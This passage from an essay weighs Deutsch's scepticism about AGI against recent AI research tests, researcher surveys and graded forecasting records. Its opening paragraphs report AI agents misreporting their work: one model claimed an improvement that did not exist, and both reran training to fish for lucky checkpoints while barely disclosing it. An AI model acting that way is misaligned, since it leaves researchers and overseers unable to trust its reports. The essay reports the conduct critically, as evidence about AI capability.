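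*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a more demanding test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models had to invent a way of improving an AI model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent human technique that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain, or 15 per cent after allowing for the fact that it slowed training down. The model also seems to have copied methods it already knew. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one in its write-up.

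Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet barely mentioned them in its write-up. Popper would have seen this as the opposite of criticism, since the models were protecting a failed guess. Newer models that had probably seen the human technique in training still did not match its published results, so having the right idea was not the only difficulty.

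Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each question. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original papers' authors graded the agents' papers and clearly rejected both, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas closely resembled the authors' own. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours and left more than half of their budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of making new conjectures. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach.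 But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

METR's latest tests suggest that newer models still have this weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

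These failures contrast with AI's success on famous mathematical problems. One explanation is that a mathematician or a proof checker can determine definitively whether a proof works. AI research also requires deciding what would count as good evidence and when to give up on an idea, and the agents were weakest at these decisions.

### Could AI find the idea that Deutsch thinks is missing?

Faster research will not bring AGI much closer if the missing idea is philosophical and AI mainly speeds up experiments. Suppose a project spends 90 per cent of its time on engineering and 10 per cent on finding the right idea. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the project takes 19 per cent of the original time (9 + 10). Even if the engineering took no time, the whole project would be only ten times faster. If nobody knows which experiments bear on creativity, the share that AI can speed up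 may be much smaller. AI's poor results with philosophical arguments are also discouraging, because finding a philosophical idea requires telling good arguments from bad ones.

People could still use AI to look for the idea. A philosopher with a theory of creativity could have agents turn it into a program within days and find out where it fails, which would once have taken a team of programmers months. Deutsch has not discussed this use, but it fits his view that AI will greatly speed up human progress.

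An AI system that produced the theory by itself, however, would already be an AGI by Deutsch's standard. This version of the route therefore works only if training, added parts or groups of agents have first made the system creative.

AI researchers might also build an AGI without understanding it, by trying huge numbers of new learning methods and keeping the ones that work best. Such a search needs a standard for what to keep, and Deutsch thinks no predefined test can identify creativity. But by his own account, evolution produced creativity while selecting only for accurate copying. An automated search might likewise keep a creative program for some unrelated reason. It might also discard one for refusing to do its task, as Hall imagined OpenAI's programmers doing with the chatbot that refused to chat.

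## What does the dispute mean for forecasts of AGI?

A forecaster who thinks the current approach leads to AGI can use the rate of improvement in AI to estimate when AGI will arrive. If AGI instead depends on an idea that nobody has had, that rate is almost no help in predicting the date. The idea could come next month or in two hundred years, and test scores might rise the same way in either case.

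### Prediction and prophecy

Popper thought that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow. He argued this in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), against people who claimed to have found laws of history. What happens to a society depends heavily on what its members discover. But anyone who could work out today what scientists will first discover in 2050 would have made the discovery today. So nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on such discoveries. Popper thought that a calculating machine could not predict its own future results either.

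Deutsch builds on this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls a conclusion about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if nobody can know it yet. An astronomer who calculates the next eclipse from the laws of motion is predicting. Thomas Malthus was prophesying when he warned in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply, because he could not account for farming methods that people had yet to invent. In the essay that the Oxford Martin School published, Deutsch accused AI researchers of "prophesying" their own success. Besides Turing's forecast for 2000, he mentioned the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, who in 1968 expected thinking machines by 2001.

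Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a future discovery, but people can sometimes tell that discoveries of a certain kind are coming. In 1950, for example, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would be able to store about a billion binary digits. He thought they would imitate a person so well that, after five minutes of questions, an average judge would have at most a 70 per cent chance of picking out the machine. He was right about the memory, although he made the forecast before anyone had invented the silicon chip. Home computers in 2000 commonly had 128 megabytes of memory, which is just over a billion binary digits. But a program that could imitate a person that well arrived about 25 years later than he predicted and needed a far bigger machine.

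Computer memory grew steadily because thousands of engineers kept making small improvements, and when one idea failed, another usually worked. The arrival of a single idea follows no such trend, so AGI can be predicted the way memory growth was only if it needs many ordinary improvements rather than one particular insight that nobody is working towards.

### Combining the two cases

A forecaster who isn't sure whether the present route is enough can estimate the chance of AGI in each case and then combine them. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the present route suffices, and that if it does, there is a 70 per cent chance of AGI within six years. If it doesn't, suppose the missing idea has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in any given year and leads to AGI at once. The chance that it arrives within six years is then:

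1 − 0.98^6 ≈ 0.11

The total is:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.11 ≈ 0.47

Somebody who agrees with all of this except the first number gets a very different answer:

| Chance that the present route suffices | Chance of AGI within six years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 60% | 47% |
| 100% | 70% |

Two people can agree about every test score, and about how fast the scores are rising, and still make forecasts 30 percentage points apart. They disagree mostly about the first number, which depends on what general intelligence is and how a system could come to have it. Better data on trends would therefore do little to change a sceptic's forecast. If new evidence raised the 70 per cent to 90, the forecaster whose first number was 60 per cent would go from 47 to 59 per cent, but the one whose first number was 10 would only go from 17 to 19.

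The sceptic's forecast depends far more on the 2 per cent yearly chance of finding the missing idea, which is a pure guess. If AI helped people look for it and that chance rose to 5 per cent, the sceptic's total would rise from 17 to 31 per cent.

Deutsch would object to giving the idea a probability. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he contrasts Russian roulette, where a player can calculate the odds, with the future of civilisation. That future depends on knowledge that people have not created yet, so nobody can list the possible outcomes. He has a point, since there is no record or mechanism from which to work out the 2 per cent. But a government deciding whether to prepare for AGI has to treat it as more or less likely, even if it declines to name a number.

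### What researchers expect

The best-known survey on the first number comes from AAAI, a large scientific society for AI researchers. Of those who answered, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The survey had 475 participants, but the 76 per cent may come from far fewer, because AAAI (2025) let people choose which themes to answer questions on. Only 31 per cent chose the theme of robots and other embodied AI, for instance.

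This result supports Deutsch less than it seems to. The question was about scaling what exists, whereas the present route also includes better methods, so a researcher could reject scaling alone and still give the present route a 60 per cent chance. Demis Hassabis, for example, expects AGI within about a decade but thinks it will probably take one or two more breakthroughs, so he too could have answered "unlikely". The survey is also old for this field, since the panel behind it finished its work in spring 2025, before AI had solved any famous open problem in mathematics.

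AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. It asked some of them to forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called "high-level machine intelligence". Their combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a 2022 survey of 738 researchers.

A newer survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May 2026. The institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. It counted a commercially available system as AGI if it met two conditions:

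1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80 per cent. The median forecast for when this would happen, if it does, was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. The experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), not 50 per cent, because they allowed a 20 per cent chance that it won't happen this century. The implied chance by 2039 is roughly 20 per cent.

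In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected something similar much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. They also think AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Several of their methods simply extend a recent trend, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and put that milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028.

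Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's report on Anthropic now implies at below 4 per cent. The group has been candid about its surprise, and progress was faster than its model predicted. But a model that went so wrong in three months is a weak basis for forecasting the next thirteen months. The model also helps mainly with estimating the second number in the invented example, the chance of AGI soon if the present route suffices.

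### How the definition changes the date

AI Impacts asked its other participants about "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2116, 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. The gap is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation too. The researchers presumably imagined something different when they read about occupations than when they read about tasks, so neither date deserves much weight on its own.

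In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three events that people often confuse. First, a system with a certain ability exists, perhaps only inside the company that made it. Later, people use it widely, and later still it changes the economy. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before it raised productivity across the sector. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

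Forecasting websites have to define AGI precisely enough to settle bets, and their definitions tend to be easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for the arrival of AGI on one of them, Metaculus, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

Definitions do not explain all of the difference, however. The AI Futures Project requires AI to beat top experts, while the Forecasting Research Institute requires it to beat only the 90th percentile, yet the AI Futures Project's date is much earlier. The institute's conditions on price and availability could delay its date by a few years, but hardly by twenty. The two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve, or about how far current methods can take it. The institute also asked its question before the autumn's results in mathematics.

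None of these definitions is close to Deutsch's. The imaginary office system that does most paid work but never chooses its own problems could satisfy any of them without being a person. The same forecaster might reasonably put a 60 per cent chance on the present route leading to AGI in the performance sense and a 10 per cent chance on it leading to AGI in Deutsch's sense. With the other invented numbers unchanged, that person's forecasts would be 47 per cent for AGI in the performance sense and 17 per cent for AGI in Deutsch's sense, and the two would be consistent.

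### Whose forecasts have come true?

Early AI forecasters, including Turing and Clarke, were much too optimistic. Sarma and colleagues also mention an analysis of old predictions, based on little data, which found that people tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked. The researchers in the 2023 survey put high-level machine intelligence 24 years ahead, and the experts of 2026 also chose a year 24 years ahead. Both figures fit the earlier pattern, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of them.

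Since about 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest in which they predicted that the best model would solve 12.7 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20 per cent extremely unlikely, but the best model reached about 50. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median prediction was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

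Almost everyone underestimated how soon AI would make progress on open problems in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median of 339 experts gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially, by 2040. A quarter of the panel gave at least 81 per cent and another quarter 30 per cent or less. AI met that standard in 2026. Gary Marcus had called the idea "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and Todd had put the chance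 of such progress by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

Todd concludes that over 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that whatever the leaders expect in six months will take six to 18 months. He had argued for early AGI himself, so he has some stake in this conclusion, but he also assessed his own wrong forecasts.

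The company leaders' dated predictions look worse one at a time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three that failed in 2025:

- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code.
- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce.

The site picks the most dramatic predictions, so its list probably makes these men look rasher than they usually are. Amodei's forecast also seems more premature than foolish, since The Next Web has reported that Claude writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code.

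Fortune reported three later predictions in September 2025. Musk now expected AI to surpass the smartest human in 2026. With less than a month of 2026 left, the best agents still fall short of a professional on most freelance projects, so this prediction will almost certainly fail too. Amodei expected AI to beat people "in almost everything" by 2027. Altman said he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that could do things people cannot, but this is so vague that AI's recent results in mathematics arguably fulfil it already.

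The AI Futures Project has the most carefully graded forecasting record. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI might progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace they had described, and they later raised their estimate to about 75 per cent. They graded themselves, but they published numbers that anybody could check. Revenue, however, grew faster than they had predicted. Todd points out that they expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

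Deutsch's record of forecasts about AI is short. He admitted to Naval in 2023 that he had thought a chatbot as good as ChatGPT was decades away, and his remark about the Riemann hypothesis also underestimated AI. Neither forecast was about when AGI would arrive, and his philosophy does not imply that chatbots should improve slowly. But both were judgements about what a program without creativity could do, and he has to judge that well to be confident that the current approach to AI won't lead to AGI.

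These records support extending trends for a few years when a test can measure the result. They are weaker evidence about whether the current approach is enough to reach AGI, because nobody has built one yet. The mathematical results are somewhat relevant to that question, because many people who accepted the trends still expected a gap between solving set problems and finding something new, and AI crossed that gap in mathematics decades before the median researcher expected.

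### What would Deutsch's theory have to rule out?

Deutsch's claim that better AI is not progress towards AGI is compatible with any test score. It also gives no date for AGI, so AGI could arrive soon or much later without counting against it. To be testable by Popper's standard, a forecast based on the claim would have to rule out a specific observable event.

Two remarks Deutsch made to Naval come close to being forecasts. He guessed that a chatbot given one sentence of *On the Origin of Species* and asked for the rest of the page would write good English that said nothing beyond that sentence. He also said that a creative thinker can use a failed conjecture to make a better one, and that existing systems cannot. The second remark would make the better forecast, because people can often follow how a system's attempts change. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. GPT-6 Astra did something like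 improving on failed conjectures in ARC Prize's games, but the models in Epoch AI's test did not.

Deutsch told Sana that the sign of AGI's approach will be a published theory. This implies a broader forecast, that nobody will build an AGI before somebody has explained how creativity works. Testing this forecast requires a way to recognise an AGI without asking how its developers made it. Otherwise a defender of Deutsch's view could dismiss any trained system on the ground that training cannot produce an AGI, much as Adler fitted every patient to his theory of inferiority.

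The conditions Deutsch accepted from Altman are a good start, and one could sharpen them into a forecast like this:

> Before 2035, no system trained on data and rewards will take up a problem nobody gave it, find an explanation that specialists accept as new and important, and give a good reason for choosing that problem, unless somebody has first published a successful theory of creativity.

The specialists should not know whether a person or a machine wrote the explanation. Deutsch has allowed that AGIs might evolve in a virtual world without anyone understanding creativity, so he would need to say in advance how such evolution differs from very large-scale training. He would also have to agree not to claim afterwards that the developers had stumbled on the missing idea without noticing. If a system then succeeded under these conditions, he would be wrong.

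The opposite view, that the present route suffices, runs its risk when AGI fails to arrive. In the invented example, six years without AGI should reduce the forecaster's 60 per cent to about 34:

(0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.89) ≈ 0.34

The 0.3 is the chance of seeing no AGI in six years if the present route suffices, and the 0.89 is the chance if it doesn't. A delay is therefore evidence for Deutsch's side, though far from decisive. A forecaster who responds to each missed date only by choosing a later one, as Musk did when he moved his forecast from 2025 to 2026, ignores that evidence.
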